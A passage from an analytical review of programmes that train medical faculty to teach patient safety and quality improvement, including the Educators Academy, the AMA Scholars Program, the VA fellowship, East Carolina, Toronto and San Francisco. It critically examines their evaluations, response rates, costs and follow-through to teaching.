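The Academy trained 507 doctors in the period that Oyler and colleagues evaluated. In 2019, two to seven years after attending, 114 of them answered a follow-up survey. (The paper gives the response rate as 24%, but 114 of 507 is 22%. The researchers may have left out people they could not reach.) Of those who replied, 60% had developed at least two curricula in safety or quality improvement, 85% had mentored at least two projects, and 96% would recommend the course.

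Oyler and colleagues estimate that the respondents had mentored at least 444 projects. They don't set out the calculation in full, but it is easy to rebuild from the survey's answer bands, using the lowest number in each:

- 25% of the 114 had mentored two or three projects: 28.5 × 2 = 57.
- 10% had mentored four or five: 11.4 × 4 = about 46.
- 50% were in the top band, which the estimate counts as six each: 57 × 6 = 342.

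Before rounding, the total is 444.6. It leaves out anyone who mentored only one project and counts the 393 doctors who didn't reply as having mentored none. It is therefore a cautious minimum for the number of projects, provided the respondents remembered correctly.

The survey is much weaker evidence about a typical attendee. Respondents averaged about 3.9 projects each. If the attendees who didn't respond did no projects, the average for all 507 falls to 0.9. If they did half as many as the respondents, the total is about 1,200 and the average is 2.4. If they did just as many, the total is nearly 2,000. The figures for curricula are even less certain. About 68 respondents (60%) had developed at least two curricula, which is 13% of all attendees if nobody else did so and 91% if everybody else did.

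The estimate also counts projects that attendees mentored, whether or not the Academy was involved. Oyler and colleagues call the projects a "ripple effect" of the training, but most attendees were already doing this work. In the survey before the course, only 18% said they had no formal position and weren't teaching the subject. Residency programmes have to involve their trainees in quality improvement, so somebody would have mentored many of these projects anyway. The paper gives no baseline count of the projects or curricula that attendees had produced before the course.

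Residency programme directors made up 6% of the attendees who answered the first survey and 16% of those who answered the second, and the share running courses for residents or fellows rose from 18% to 31%. These increases may not reflect promotions, because the first survey had 424 respondents and the second had 114. The number of programme directors fell from 25 to 18, so in principle all 18 could have held the job from the start and simply been more likely to reply. Some attendees surely did gain new roles, since doctors tend to be promoted over two to seven years whether or not they attend a conference.

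There is little sign that attendees went on to train their colleagues. The share who taught other faculty was 50% before the course and 41% in the follow-up. Differences in who replied may have affected these figures too, but the share would probably have risen if the course had led many more attendees to teach other faculty.

### A year spent on one project

The American Medical Association set up the Health Systems Science Scholars Program in 2018. Health systems science is the study of how health care is delivered, how professionals work together and how to improve both. It includes patient safety and quality improvement, along with subjects such as health policy and the social causes of illness.

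*Health Systems Science Scholars Program* (Santen, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-month programme that began each December with an introductory workshop. Scholars also attended three webinars and, halfway through the year, two more days of workshops. In between, they met in groups of five or six with a faculty member and a graduate of an earlier year, mostly to work through problems with one another's projects. The faculty member also met each scholar alone twice.

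Every applicant had to propose a project and supply a letter of support from their institution. A dean who had signed one may have found it harder to refuse the scholar an hour in the timetable later. But the requirement also excluded anyone whose institution wasn't interested, so the programme worked mainly with schools that already wanted to teach the subject.

From 2019 to 2022, 184 people applied, the organisers accepted 117, and 108 finished. They came from 72 of the 155 American medical schools. If each of those schools had at least one working project by the end, the programme would have reached nearly half of them all by training 108 people.

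When the scholars handed in their final reports, 52 projects were complete, 28 were being implemented and 28 were at the planning stage. Santen and colleagues write that each scholar implemented health systems science at their institution, which is inconsistent with the 28 projects still being planned. Fifteen of the 108 projects only assessed what a school needed, which can be done without teaching anyone. Eighty projects were complete or being implemented, equal to 68% of the number of people who began the programme (117).

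That is still a good result for a single year, because a medical school can take longer than that just to approve a curriculum change. Santen and colleagues did not expect every scholar to finish in time. But they don't report what happened next, so it is unclear whether any of the 28 planned projects became courses that still run today, or whether the completed ones lasted more than one term.

Safety was also the subject of only a minority of projects. Thirty-nine covered patient safety or quality improvement, and 56 covered health systems science broadly, which may have included some safety. A project could fall under more than one heading. So although the programme had 108 graduates, it trained fewer teachers of patient safety than that.

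Both this evaluation and the Academy's claim some success at Kirkpatrick level 4 (results). Santen and colleagues count the scholars' projects as results for their institutions, and Oyler and colleagues count abstracts, publications and talks. These measures are closer to level 3, since they record what the teachers did. Neither evaluation measured whether patients were safer.

### Remembering how confident you used to be

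At the end of the programme, scholars answered 11 questions about their confidence and commitment on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"). They answered each question twice, once for how they felt at the time and once for how they remembered feeling before the programme. All 11 averages rose. Average confidence in applying systems thinking went from 2.34 to 3.24, confidence in assessing what learners knew from 2.11 to 3.05, and commitment to teaching the subject from 3.05 to 3.68. Nearly every scholar answered, so this survey, unlike the Academy's, has no serious problem with missing replies.

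Evaluators ask about the past this way because training can change the standard people use to rate themselves, an effect researchers call response shift. Suppose a doctor gives herself a 3 for assessing learners before the course starts. During the year she discovers that her multiple-choice quizzes mostly test memory, and she learns to write better ones. At the end she gives herself a 3 again, but by a stricter standard, so comparing the two ratings would show no progress. If she instead rates her earlier ability at the end, she will probably say 2, and the survey will show the improvement.

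Now suppose another doctor has learned nothing. After a year of workshops, calls and a project, he assumes he must have improved. He rates himself a 3 now and guesses he was a 2 before, so his form looks the same as hers.

Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results*, describe an earlier study in which students reported considerable improvement after a course that had not worked. They give two likely reasons for the inflated ratings: people assume that a course has taught them what it was meant to, and people who have worked hard on a course want to believe it was worthwhile. A year-long programme with a compulsory project seems likely to encourage both.

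Schiekirka and colleagues then tested how much difference the method makes. They had 83 German medical students rate themselves on 33 specific points before and after a six-week course on the heart and lungs. After the course, the students also rated how they had been at the start. The average gain was 58.9% using the ratings from the first day and 62.2% using the remembered ones, so relying on memory inflated the gain only slightly.

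If the scholars' memories were as good as the students', nearly all of their reported gains would be real, but their memories probably weren't quite as good. The students rated statements that leave little room for interpretation, such as that they knew the five main risk factors for coronary artery disease, whereas the scholars had to remember how confident they had been in "leading change", possibly a year earlier.

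Asking people to rate themselves at the start would have fixed the problem of memory, but not the bigger problem that all of these ratings measure how people see themselves. At Lessons Learnt, junior doctors' confidence appeared to grow faster than their knowledge. Sonstein and Hommel used a better design at their Texas workshop, measuring both knowledge and confidence beforehand and again one month and six months later. The Scholars Program could have done something similar by asking each scholar to criticise a flawed lesson plan in December and another a year later.

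The survey's scales also had low reliability. Santen and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly people's answers to a set of questions correlate. It usually falls between 0 and 1, and researchers generally want at least 0.7. The seven questions on confidence scored 0.63 for the "before" answers and 0.68 for the "after" answers, and the four on commitment scored 0.56 and 0.51. Santen and colleagues call these values acceptable, but all four are below 0.7.

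To see what such a score means, suppose the answers to each question vary by about the same amount. With *k* questions and an average correlation of *r* between them, alpha is then:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*r* is about 0.2 both for seven questions with an alpha of 0.63 and for four questions with an alpha of 0.51. So knowing how a scholar answered one question about commitment would help you very little in predicting their answer to another.

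The low alpha matters less than the problem of memory, because Santen and colleagues analysed each question separately. There is no strong reason to expect a doctor who is confident about leading change to be confident about evaluating courses too, so a low alpha mostly means that nobody should add the answers up and call the total "confidence". It is more worrying for commitment, because answers to four questions about commitment to similar work ought to correlate more strongly. The organisers had also combined related ideas in some questions to keep the survey short, so two scholars may have answered the same question with different things in mind.

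### A paid year in the veterans' health system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. It started a one-year fellowship in patient safety in July 2007 with eleven fellows, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Patient Safety Fellowships*. The programme is still small. The VA Pittsburgh Healthcare System's *Inter-professional Fellowship Program in Patient Safety* (2024) lists six sites for 2024–25, the same number as at the start.

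Fellows are doctors who have finished specialist training or people with an advanced degree in another field. Pittsburgh has taken nurses, psychologists, engineers, pharmacists and dentists. Under the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Interprofessional Fellowship Program in Patient Safety* (2008), each site could have up to two fellows a year, and the VA paid them. Clinician fellows spent about 75% of their time on patient safety and no more than 25% treating patients.

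Fellows spend much of that time doing the work of a hospital safety department. At Pittsburgh, they take part in root cause analyses of real incidents and sit on the committees that run the hospital. They also do an analysis similar to the chemical engineers' HAZOP, asking how each step in a care process might fail. Each fellow leads at least one improvement project, and recent fellows could join research on the safety of insulin pumps.

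Watts, Carluzzo and Webb surveyed the programme's alumni for *Career Impact of the National Interprofessional Fellowship in Patient Safety* (2025). Of the 117 alumni, 84 (72%) took part. Among those who did, 63 (75%) had a role teaching patient safety and quality improvement, and 53 (63%) had published at least one paper on the subject. Their jobs varied widely, but the most common were in educating health professionals. Asked about their own expertise, 77% said they were very or extremely knowledgeable.

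Most alumni replied, so the missing answers matter much less here than at the Academy. At least 54% of all the fellowship's alumni now teach the subject, even if none of the 33 who did not reply do, and the share could be as high as 82% if all of them do. The survey's summary does not include how much they teach, and a monthly seminar and a full course could both count as a teaching role.

The main purpose of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) patient safety fellowship is to train leaders, and the VA expected applicants to be interested in a VA career in patient safety. *Outcomes of an Interprofessional Patient Safety Fellowship Program* (Mu, Hagle and colleagues, 2021) reports that 67% of graduates from eight years of the fellowship in Milwaukee went into leadership posts in quality and safety. Some graduates go straight into running patient safety at the VA. The VA's *Interprofessional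 Fellowship in Patient Safety Post-Doctoral Fellowship* gives patient safety manager and performance improvement coordinator as examples of the jobs graduates took.

Someone who manages safety at a hospital can also teach it, and probably teaches it better for having done the work. A fellow gets at most a year of managing safety and teaching it, but that is a much better start than a conference offers. But most fellows are early in their careers and take new jobs afterwards, so a hospital can't easily use the fellowship to train its own senior doctors.

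The VA also sponsors a two-year fellowship, Quality Scholars, at 11 sites. The Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VA Quality Scholars Fellowship Program* lists teaching among the fellowship's four aims, so it may suit future educators better. There is little evidence on what a second year adds. *Education Research*, a study of quality training for neurology residents, summarises two surveys of graduates from other long programmes. After a two-year leadership track during residency, 87% were still involved in quality improvement one to seven years later. Among graduates of a VA programme for chief residents, 70% were still running improvement projects after one to nine years. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the gap of 17 percentage points does not measure the effect of the extra time.

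### What the extra months buy

The three main evaluations also measured different things at different times:

| | Educators Academy | Scholars Program | VA fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.5 days | 12 months, part-time | 12 months, about 75% on safety |
| People | 507 attendees | 117 accepted | 117 alumni |
| What the evaluation counted | Developed at least two curricula | Project complete or being implemented | Has a role teaching the subject |
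| When | 2–7 years later | End of the programme | Varies by year of graduation |
| Possible range, allowing for missing people | 13–91% | 68–76% | 54–82% |

The longer programs use their extra months in different ways. The Scholars Program offered only a few more days of formal teaching than the Academy. The rest of the year gave scholars time to work on a project at home, with a deadline and a group that would ask about their progress. This support seems most useful to someone who knows roughly what to teach but might not get round to it. The VA's year gives fellows practice, because they can join a series of real investigations and see which recommendations the hospital ignores.

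The fellowship takes far more time per person than the Academy. If a year has 220 working days, a fellow spends about 165 on safety, as much as 66 people combined spend at the Academy. Even in the worst case, where only 13% of attendees develop two or more curricula, about nine of those 66 people would do so, while the fellowship would produce at most one teacher.

Most of those nine people were probably teaching the subject already, so this comparison may overstate the Academy's advantage. If only one in ten of them developed the curricula because of the Academy, the advantage disappears. The fellowship's figures have the same problem to some degree, since someone willing to spend a year studying patient safety would likely have ended up working in it anyway. The choice also depends on what a country lacks. A short course suits people who already have a teaching post and some knowledge of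 safety, but a country with hardly any experts needs a way to train them.

None of the evaluations had a comparison group, so they can't show how much the training changed what people did, let alone how much each extra month added. The 67 applicants the Scholars Program turned down could have served as a rough comparison group, since they had also proposed projects and found institutions to support them. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, but a short survey could have shown how many of their projects went ahead anyway.

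The Academy could test the value of extra months more directly. It could choose half of one year's attendees at random, give them a mentor and a monthly group call for the following year, and ask everyone two years later for the timetable of a course they had designed. The calls might also make the mentored half easier to reach for the follow-up survey, so the organisers would need to try just as hard to reach the others.

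## Training faculty inside their own medical school: East Carolina, Toronto and San Francisco

A doctor who comes home from a national course still has to find students to teach and room in the timetable. Three universities trained faculty where they already worked. East Carolina University trained them before a new curriculum began. The University of Toronto taught them alongside their residents. The University of California, San Francisco, gave faculty the teaching job first, then prepared them for each part shortly before they taught it.

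### A year of training at East Carolina

East Carolina's Brody School of Medicine wanted all its medical students to learn health systems science, including patient safety and quality improvement. Its leaders thought they first needed faculty who understood the subject, so in January 2014 they opened the Teachers of Quality Academy. *The Teachers of Quality Academy* (Baxley, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) explains that the school trained faculty in-house because outside courses take them away from their daily work, and because a class drawn from many institutions has little chance to practise on their own hospitals.

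The school planned for 20 participants but admitted 37 because so many people wanted to join, according to the American Medical Association's *New faculty training program aims to transform medical education*. The participants came from medicine, nursing, public health and allied health, and ranged from senior residents to senior professors.

Participants began with 12 online modules, which gave everyone the same basic knowledge. Between March and November they attended six two-day sessions. East Carolina University's *Teachers of Quality Academy* lists measurement, patient safety, teamwork and the health of whole populations among the topics. Between sessions they worked on improvement projects in small groups with a mentor. They also enrolled in three online graduate courses on designing, teaching and evaluating a curriculum, but only eight had earned the full credential by May 2015.

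Each participant also had to produce something for the new student curriculum. These included a simulated root cause analysis, a case on the safety of insulin doses in hospital, and a redesigned patient safety class for students on placements. One of the improvement projects aimed to reduce dangerously low blood sugar on a medical ward, so participants were working on the same sort of problem in both their clinical work and their teaching.

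The school admitted 37 people to the Academy, 31 committed after the first session, and 27 finished. Baxley and colleagues give a completion rate of 87%, counting from the 31 who committed. Counting from the 37 admitted, the rate is 73%. Nineteen of those who finished (70%, or 51% of those admitted) took a formal part in designing and delivering the student curriculum. That is a good follow-through rate, although "designing and delivering" could include someone who wrote a module and left the teaching to a colleague.

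The Academy's budget was $500,187, or about $18,500 for each person who finished. The medical school spent $414,044 of this on release time, paying for the hours that faculty spent away from their usual work. Materials, speakers' fees and other practical costs came to $29,143. A school that ran the same sessions without paying for release time would save most of the money but would probably lose more than four people to competing demands.

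### Twenty-seven graduates and 30 colleagues

East Carolina's evaluation had a comparison group, unlike those of the national programmes. Walsh, Lazorick and colleagues (2019) compared the 27 people who finished the programme with 30 who had not taken part, in a second paper, *The Teachers of Quality Academy*. They assessed both groups before, during and one year after the programme, using questionnaires about people's own skills, tests of knowledge, and records of publications and career progress.

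By the end of the programme, participants' ratings of their own knowledge and skills had risen significantly compared with the other group's. Participants also did substantially better in scholarly work on the subject, leadership and career advancement.

The results of the knowledge tests seem to have been less impressive. In their abstract, Walsh and colleagues report that participants retained their knowledge between the start and the end of the programme, but they don't claim that participants did better than the comparison group. They probably would not have written "retained" if the gain had been large. Perhaps the volunteers already knew much of what the tests covered, in which case the Academy may have given them confidence and practice more than new facts.

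The programme's design partly explains the gap in scholarly work. The Academy expected its participants to present their teaching material at a campus event, and nearly all of them presented their projects at another. Six also wrote chapters for a textbook that the American Medical Association supported. The comparison group had no such programme pushing them to publish.

The career results are doubtful too, because the volunteers might have won promotion anyway. Comparing only those who finished makes this worse, since it leaves out the people who ran short of time. With 37 places and more demand than expected, the school could have drawn lots for the last dozen or so places and followed the careers of the people who missed out.

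The measures that Walsh and colleagues list in the abstract do not include how much each group taught. The abstract therefore gives no figure for the 30 colleagues to compare with the 70% who worked on the student curriculum, and some of those colleagues may have taught the subject too.

Lazorick, Teherani and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing Faculty to Incorporate Health Systems Science into the Clinical Learning Environment*, later studied what participants thought the long-term effects were and which factors were associated with lasting effects. Participants can say what they still use and what helped them, but they are less able to judge what they would have been doing if they had never joined.

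Luan Lawson, one of the Academy's organisers, spoke at a webinar summarised in Rowe (2020), *IAMSE Spring 2020 WAS Session 4 Highlights*. The notes list strong sponsorship, protected time and work that participants could apply immediately as desirable features, and describe mentoring as "critical". This advice is based on experience, and nobody tested it by running the Academy without mentors.

### From training teachers to training managers

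The Academy's original funding, a grant from the American Medical Association, ended in September 2018, and the university and the local health system agreed to pay for the Academy from then on, according to East Carolina University's *Teachers of Quality*. A tenth group started in September 2026.

But its purpose has drifted. By the time the fourth group began, the 78 graduates of the first three had produced 64 improvement initiatives and 27 additions to the curriculum. Baxley and colleagues list 20 initiatives and 15 teaching products from the 27 people in the first group. If both counts followed the same rules, the next 51 graduates produced 44 initiatives but only 12 additions to the curriculum.

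The current programme has 12 monthly sessions, half of them on leadership, and gives priority to pairs or teams such as a medical director and a nurse manager. East Carolina University still expects participants to teach the people around them, but none of the five learning outcomes it lists is about teaching. ECU Health reports that the seventh group's 37 graduates came from hospitals and clinics across the region and included people training as hospital administrators.

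This may be a sensible use of the money. A health system that helps pay for training will want better care in return, and medical students benefit from learning in a better-run hospital. The school may also have had enough teachers after the first few groups. But anyone counting the Academy's graduates as new teachers should probably give most weight to the early ones.

### Learning beside the residents in Toronto

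At Toronto, Brian Wong, Jeannette Goguen and Kaveh Shojania designed a single course for people who needed to learn quality improvement and people who would need to teach it. The Department of Medicine's *Co-Learning Curriculum in Quality Improvement* describes how a faculty member was supposed to progress. A specialist with little training in the subject attends the sessions alongside the residents and watches how an experienced teacher presents the material. She then gets coaching on how to mentor a project and teach. Once she has the skills, she mentors a team of residents and eventually teaches the sessions herself.

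The pilot began in 2011–12 with three subspecialties. Residents and faculty attended two half-day sessions together, worked in the same teams on a project that mattered to their division, and presented the results at the end of the year. All five faculty who rated this way of learning called it above average or outstanding. But they rated their knowledge and interest higher than their comfort with teaching or supervising a project, so one year seems to have left them better informed but not confident as teachers.

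The course grew quickly, reaching 15 subspecialties in the Department of Medicine by 2015–16 and another six in paediatrics. Twenty-nine teams of residents and faculty presented their projects in 2018, according to the University of Toronto Department of Medicine (2018). By the end of the 2025–26 academic year, the department had taught 1,282 trainees and 218 faculty, and seven other Canadian universities had adopted the course.

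These totals count people who took the course, not how many of them went on to mentor. The department lists 34 current mentors across 11 programmes. If all 34 had learned through the course, about 16% of the 218 faculty would be mentoring now. The share who have ever mentored could be higher, because earlier mentors may have stopped, or lower, because some of the 34 may have been experts before they arrived. Every programme on the list has at least two mentors, which makes it less fragile than a chemical engineering department that relies on one retired engineer.

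Co-learning saves a lot of time, because the faculty's training is also the residents' class. It also puts senior doctors in the unusual position of learning alongside residents whom they supervise on the ward and may later assess. For example, a kidney specialist looking at a graph of dialysis waiting times might announce that their change has worked, while a resident who listened more carefully an hour earlier sees that the waiting time has only moved within its normal range.

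The resident might say nothing, and the specialist might avoid the question next time by not offering an opinion. Both would then learn less than in a class of equals. But a specialist who says "you're right, I misread that" shows the resident how to accept a correction, which a lecture on safety culture can only recommend. The Lucian Leape Institute's panel worried about senior doctors who belittle juniors for speaking up, and this specialist does the opposite.

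Toronto's design probably makes this easier, since an experienced teacher runs the session and nobody expects the specialist to know the answers at first. The specialist can also contribute plenty to the project, such as knowing which clinic clerk actually books the appointments. *Learning Together* (2022) drew on interviews with 34 clinicians who teach to examine whether faculty and trainees learn from each other in everyday hospital work, and what they gain from it. It started from the premise that most research misses this because it looks at how individuals learn. Rowe's notes from the East Carolina webinar are encouraging about learning together but also include the line "Teaching while practicing while learning is hard!"

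### What residents and faculty saw at Ochsner

Ochsner, a health system based in Louisiana, tried a smaller version, a course on quality improvement and patient safety that paired residents with faculty. Both groups took the same survey before the course and after its first cycle. *Implementation of a faculty development curriculum emphasizing quality improvement and patient safety* (2013) reports that the share of faculty who called their programme "not at all effective" at giving residents the tools for quality improvement fell by 15.8%.

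The survey also asked both groups how often residents took part in safety and improvement projects. Faculty reports of monthly involvement rose by 38.2%, an increase very unlikely to be chance (*P* = 0.001). Residents' own reports rose by 12%, which could easily have been chance, since a difference at least that large would turn up about 24% of the time even if nothing had changed (*P* = 0.24).

Both groups were describing what residents did, and the residents were in a better position to know. The faculty may simply have started to notice projects that were already under way. That is still useful, because a supervisor who knows about a project can help with it. But the faculty's answers are weak evidence that residents did more, and a study that surveyed only the faculty would have looked much more successful.

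### Paid coaches in San Francisco

In 2015, San Francisco used teams of faculty to build teaching materials. The following year it began requiring every medical student to work on improving a real hospital or clinic, so it immediately needed dozens of teachers. Most of the people who filled these roles had no training in the subject.

*Bridging early medical education and health systems improvement* (Lau, Pierluissi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the school met it. About 60 doctors each coach a group of five or six students, and the school pays for one day a week of each doctor's time. The improvement course has 35 three-hour sessions over 14 months, starting in August of the students' first year. The coaches also teach clinical skills and give career advice, and the school chooses them mainly for their ability to coach and mentor.

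Each project follows a one-page problem-solving form called an A3, after the paper size. To complete it, a group must describe the problem, set a target, work out what causes the gap, try a change, and study the result before deciding what to do next. One group worked in a children's urgent care clinic where 28% of patients were behind on routine immunisations. After a year, the figure had fallen to 20%.

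The coach has to draft this form before the students arrive. Planning starts seven months ahead, when each coach proposes two possible projects and the course leaders criticise them. After that, the support comes in small pieces:

| Support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Onboarding | Three or four meetings for each new coach |
| Project planning | One or two meetings with the course leaders |
| Workshop on the A3 | Four hours, required for new coaches |
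| Coach days | Two a year, each with 1.5 to 4 hours on improvement |
| Videos | Five to ten minutes a month, on the next part of the form |
| Group meetings | Monthly, to deal with problems as they come up |
| Office hours | An hour a day for three days at each of four points in the course, for help with grading |

Coaches in San Francisco get only about 8 to 14 hours of formal training in their first year, not counting meetings and some longer recorded sessions. The two-and-a-half-day Quality and Safety Educators Academy offers more. But the San Francisco coaches have someone to ask when a project goes wrong during the year, and they get a short explanation of each step just before their students reach it.

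A coach who is only one step ahead of the students, having just watched the video on causes, can help them list causes but may not have noticed in August that the clinic would never release the data the project needed. The course leaders have seen many projects fail or succeed, so the early review of projects should catch some of these mistakes. The method therefore still depends on a few experts. Five faculty members and three staff with experience in improvement and medical education support the 60 coaches.

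### Who decided that it worked

Between 2016 and 2023, 119 faculty from 15 departments guided 1,281 students through 242 projects. Teaching was part of the paid job, so the follow-through rate was close to 100% by design. No other programme for doctors described so far had this advantage. However, the rate doesn't show whether the training worked, because the coaches would have had to teach even if the workshops had been useless.

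It is harder to establish whether the coaches taught well. Every student team completed at least one cycle of planning a change, trying it, studying the result and acting on it, and Lau and colleagues conclude from this that all the coaches became competent enough to teach the course. But a team could have done that with a weak coach and a helpful course leader.

All the students also met expectations by the end, but they could resubmit work until they did. The share who passed on the first attempt ranged from 57% to 89% for the first part of the form and from 90% to 95% for the last. Coaches grade only other coaches' students, and their grades matched the leaders' more than 90% of the time. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the leaders graded without seeing the coaches' marks, but Lau and colleagues don't say they did.

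The people who designed and ran the programme therefore set the standard, checked the grades and wrote the evaluation. They had no control group. They acknowledge that they did not ask the health systems' staff for their views on the projects, and that many coaches still find this part of the job hard.

Some of the headline numbers also need careful reading. The 134,400 hours that students reportedly spent on improvement projects is exactly 1,280 students multiplied by the 105 hours in the timetable, so it seems to have been calculated rather than recorded. Only 21 of the 242 projects (9%) had safety as their priority, while 160 were about quality more broadly. In their final year, 71% of students expected improvement work to be part of their careers, but only 51% agreed that the course had prepared them for their later hospital placements.

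The school could run a fairer test without excluding anyone. Most coaches started with no training in improvement, so a few presumably had some. An outside examiner could grade the first submissions from both coaches' groups without knowing who had coached them. If the students of the previously untrained coaches did nearly as well, much of their success would be due to the training.

### Twelve full-time posts

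Sixty coaches at 20% of their time equal 12 full-time posts. They serve two classes at once, each with about 165 students, so the school pays for one post for every 27 or 28 students. If we assume a doctor's post costs $250,000 a year, the total is $3 million a year, about six times what East Carolina spent on its first group. But East Carolina was paying to train faculty, and most of San Francisco's money pays them to teach.

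Much of that teaching has nothing to do with safety or improvement. A coach stays with a group for about two years, and one day a week over that time comes to 88 days, assuming 220 working days a year. The 35 improvement sessions take 105 hours, or about 13 eight-hour days, which is 15% of the coach's paid time. Class time for these sessions accounts for just under two of the 12 posts. If each hour in class needs another two hours of planning, training and grading, the total is between five and six posts.

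A school that already pays doctors to teach clinical skills in small groups could add improvement to their duties for much less than the cost of 12 posts. A school that relies on volunteers would need new funding for most of the cost. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the programme would work without paid time.

The university also has to keep training new coaches. Lau and colleagues put turnover at 12% a year, or about seven coaches out of 60, but they also report training 49 new coaches between 2020 and 2023, or about 12 a year. An increase in the number of coaches might explain part of the difference, but a school planning a similar programme should probably budget for the higher number. The university still benefits from some of the coaches who leave, since 13 of the 30 who chose to go moved into more senior posts in education or clinical leadership there.

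## What decides whether trained faculty go on to teach

San Francisco made teaching part of its coaches' paid job, so nearly all of them taught. Most organisers can't do that because the faculty they train work for other institutions, and whether those faculty go on to teach depends on conditions there.

| Programme | Length of training | Who paid | Was a teaching slot waiting? | Follow-through rate | Strength of evidence |
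|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant workshops | 2–4 days | Industry, except for travel | No | 91% of those who replied, perhaps 19–25% of everyone | Weak: self-reports, few replies |
| Lessons Learnt | Half a day | Grants and sponsorship | Yes | 72% | Fairly good: a count of sessions |
| Teaching for Quality, Michigan | 15–18 months, part-time | Unknown | No | Unknown (about half the projects concerned teaching) | Weak |
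| Quality and Safety Educators Academy | 2.5 days | Professional societies, attendees and employers | Varied | 13–91% | Weak: few replies |
| Health Systems Science Scholars | 12 months, part-time | Unknown | No | 68–76%, counting projects | Moderate: not every project involved teaching |
| Veterans' fellowship | 12 months, mostly on safety | Department of Veterans Affairs | No | 54–82% | Moderate: most alumni replied |
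| East Carolina | About a year, part-time | The medical school and a grant | Yes | 51% of those admitted | Moderate: includes people who only designed material |
| Toronto | One academic year, part-time | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No follow-up figures |
| San Francisco coaches | 8–14 hours in the first year | The medical school | Yes | Nearly 100%, by design | Good on whether they taught, weak on how well |

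These rates measure different things. The Lessons Learnt rate counts doctors who led at least one session, while the Academy rate counts only attendees who developed at least two curricula. Even so, the length of the training seems to explain little, since half a day in north-west England did at least as well as a year at East Carolina. Having a teaching slot already waiting looks like a better explanation, but the Scholars Program and the veterans' fellowship did fairly well without one.

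### Enrolment, follow-through and turnover

The number of students a programme reaches also depends on how long its graduates keep teaching:

students reached = *N* × *f* × *s* × *y*

This is the earlier formula (faculty trained × follow-through rate × students per teacher each year) with one more term, *y*, for the years they keep teaching. Suppose an organiser trains 100 faculty, and 72% of them each teach 40 students a year for three years. They reach 100 × 0.72 × 40 × 3 = 8,640 students. If only 36% teach, they reach 4,320. To reach 8,640 at the lower rate, the organiser would have to train another 100 faculty.

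Turnover matters as much as enrolment, because the formula multiplies all four numbers. If the same share of teachers leaves at the end of each year, the average number of years a teacher stays is one divided by that share. With 20% leaving, teachers stay five years on average, and the 72 in the example eventually reach 14,400 students. With 10% leaving, they stay ten years and reach 28,800. To reach that many with 20% leaving, the organiser would have to pay for 200 training places, twice as many.

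An organisation can realistically expect to lose nearly 20% of the people it trains within a year. *An Evaluation of a Train-the-Trainer Workshop for Social Service Workers* followed 56 people in Hong Kong, mostly social workers, who had trained to run family programmes. Ten resigned within a year. Another four worked for organisations that pulled out before the programmes began, so they lost their place to teach without changing jobs. Someone who resigns may teach in the next job, but the employer that released them for training has to train someone else.

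### What 59 successful hospital teams had in common

One American initiative, which covered general teaching skills rather than safety, was large enough to compare trainers who carried out their projects with those who didn't. The Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency, paid to train 110 teams from teaching hospitals, and each team was then supposed to train other faculty at its own hospital. Researchers followed the teams for up to two years, and 59 teams (54%) reported that they had fully carried out their local project. Those 59 trained more than 1,400 faculty, or about 24 per team.

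The successful teams met more often than the others, and this difference was the least likely to be due to chance. They also had less turnover and were more likely to have protected time and some funding. They more often came from institutions with over 75 faculty in the department of medicine, and more often rated their chances of success as high.

Some of these differences may result from success rather than cause it. A team whose project is going well has more reason to meet, and its members have more reason to stay. Success is less likely to explain department size, since a training project doesn't add 75 people to a department. The teams' forecasts could be the most useful finding for an organiser. If the teams made them early on, it would be worth asking applicants how likely they are to succeed and what would stop them, which would take almost no effort.

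The agency spent $22,033 for each team that succeeded. If that figure is the whole budget divided by the 59 teams, the agency spent about $1.3 million in total, nearly half of it on teams that had not finished when the study ended.

The same programme can also have very different results in different places. *Effectiveness of a training-of-trainers model in a HIV counseling and testing program* reports on 167 people in eight Caribbean countries who completed a course for trainers. According to the programme's records, 134 of them (80%) went on to teach. In Trinidad and Tobago only 22 of 47 did, compared with 112 of 120 (93%) in the other seven countries. The course may have been taught better in some countries than in others, but a gap this large is more likely due to the conditions the new trainers returned to.

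### A place in the timetable

A good workshop may not be enough for trainers who have nowhere to teach. *A train-the-trainer education and promotion program* (Brimmer, McCleary and colleagues, 2008) evaluated a two-day workshop on chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness that causes lasting, disabling exhaustion and has no diagnostic test. The 79 participants were mostly doctors, nurses and physician assistants. The organisers paid for their travel, rooms and meals, and gave them a script, slides and case studies. Each agreed to teach colleagues afterwards, with a target of 50 people.

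Over the next few years, 28 of the 79 participants (35%) taught at least one session. Three people gave 20 of the 50 sessions and reached about half of the 2,064 attendees. Most participants had learned the material, at least in the short run. At the Chicago workshops, 41 of 44 scored 80% or more on the final test.

Brimmer and colleagues later surveyed 19 of the participants, several of whom had struggled to find chances to teach. One had offered to give a grand round, a hospital's regular lecture for its doctors, but the education committee never replied. Participants who did teach often already had an audience, such as students or members of a professional society. The three busiest trainers all taught at universities.

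For the last two workshops, the organisers screened applicants by asking whether they had somewhere to teach and knew the people in charge. That was a sensible change, but the evaluation doesn't report whether these applicants taught more than the earlier ones.

Lessons Learnt had a teaching slot and an audience at every site, and its follow-through rate was twice as high. But the number of slots also limits that rate, which may be partly why its later recruits taught less than the first group. If an organiser trains more people than the timetable needs, the rate will fall even if all of them are willing to teach.

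Other cases fit this pattern less well. East Carolina had a new curriculum for its faculty to teach, but only about half of those it admitted had a formal role in designing and delivering it. The Scholars Program had no teaching slots ready, but it gave people a year and a mentor to help them create one. Many of the veterans' fellows took jobs that included teaching. A slot therefore doesn't have to exist before training starts, though somebody has to find one eventually.

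Chemical engineering professors already control their own courses, which should make it easy for them to teach safety after the training, but too few of them answered the survey to show whether it does.

### Paying people to attend and paying them to teach

The evidence on paid time is easier to interpret if we separate pay for training from pay for teaching. The chronic fatigue workshops paid people to attend, including a $250 stipend in 2001, and about a third of them went on to teach. East Carolina spent most of its budget on releasing faculty for training, which probably helped them finish but didn't give them time to teach afterwards.

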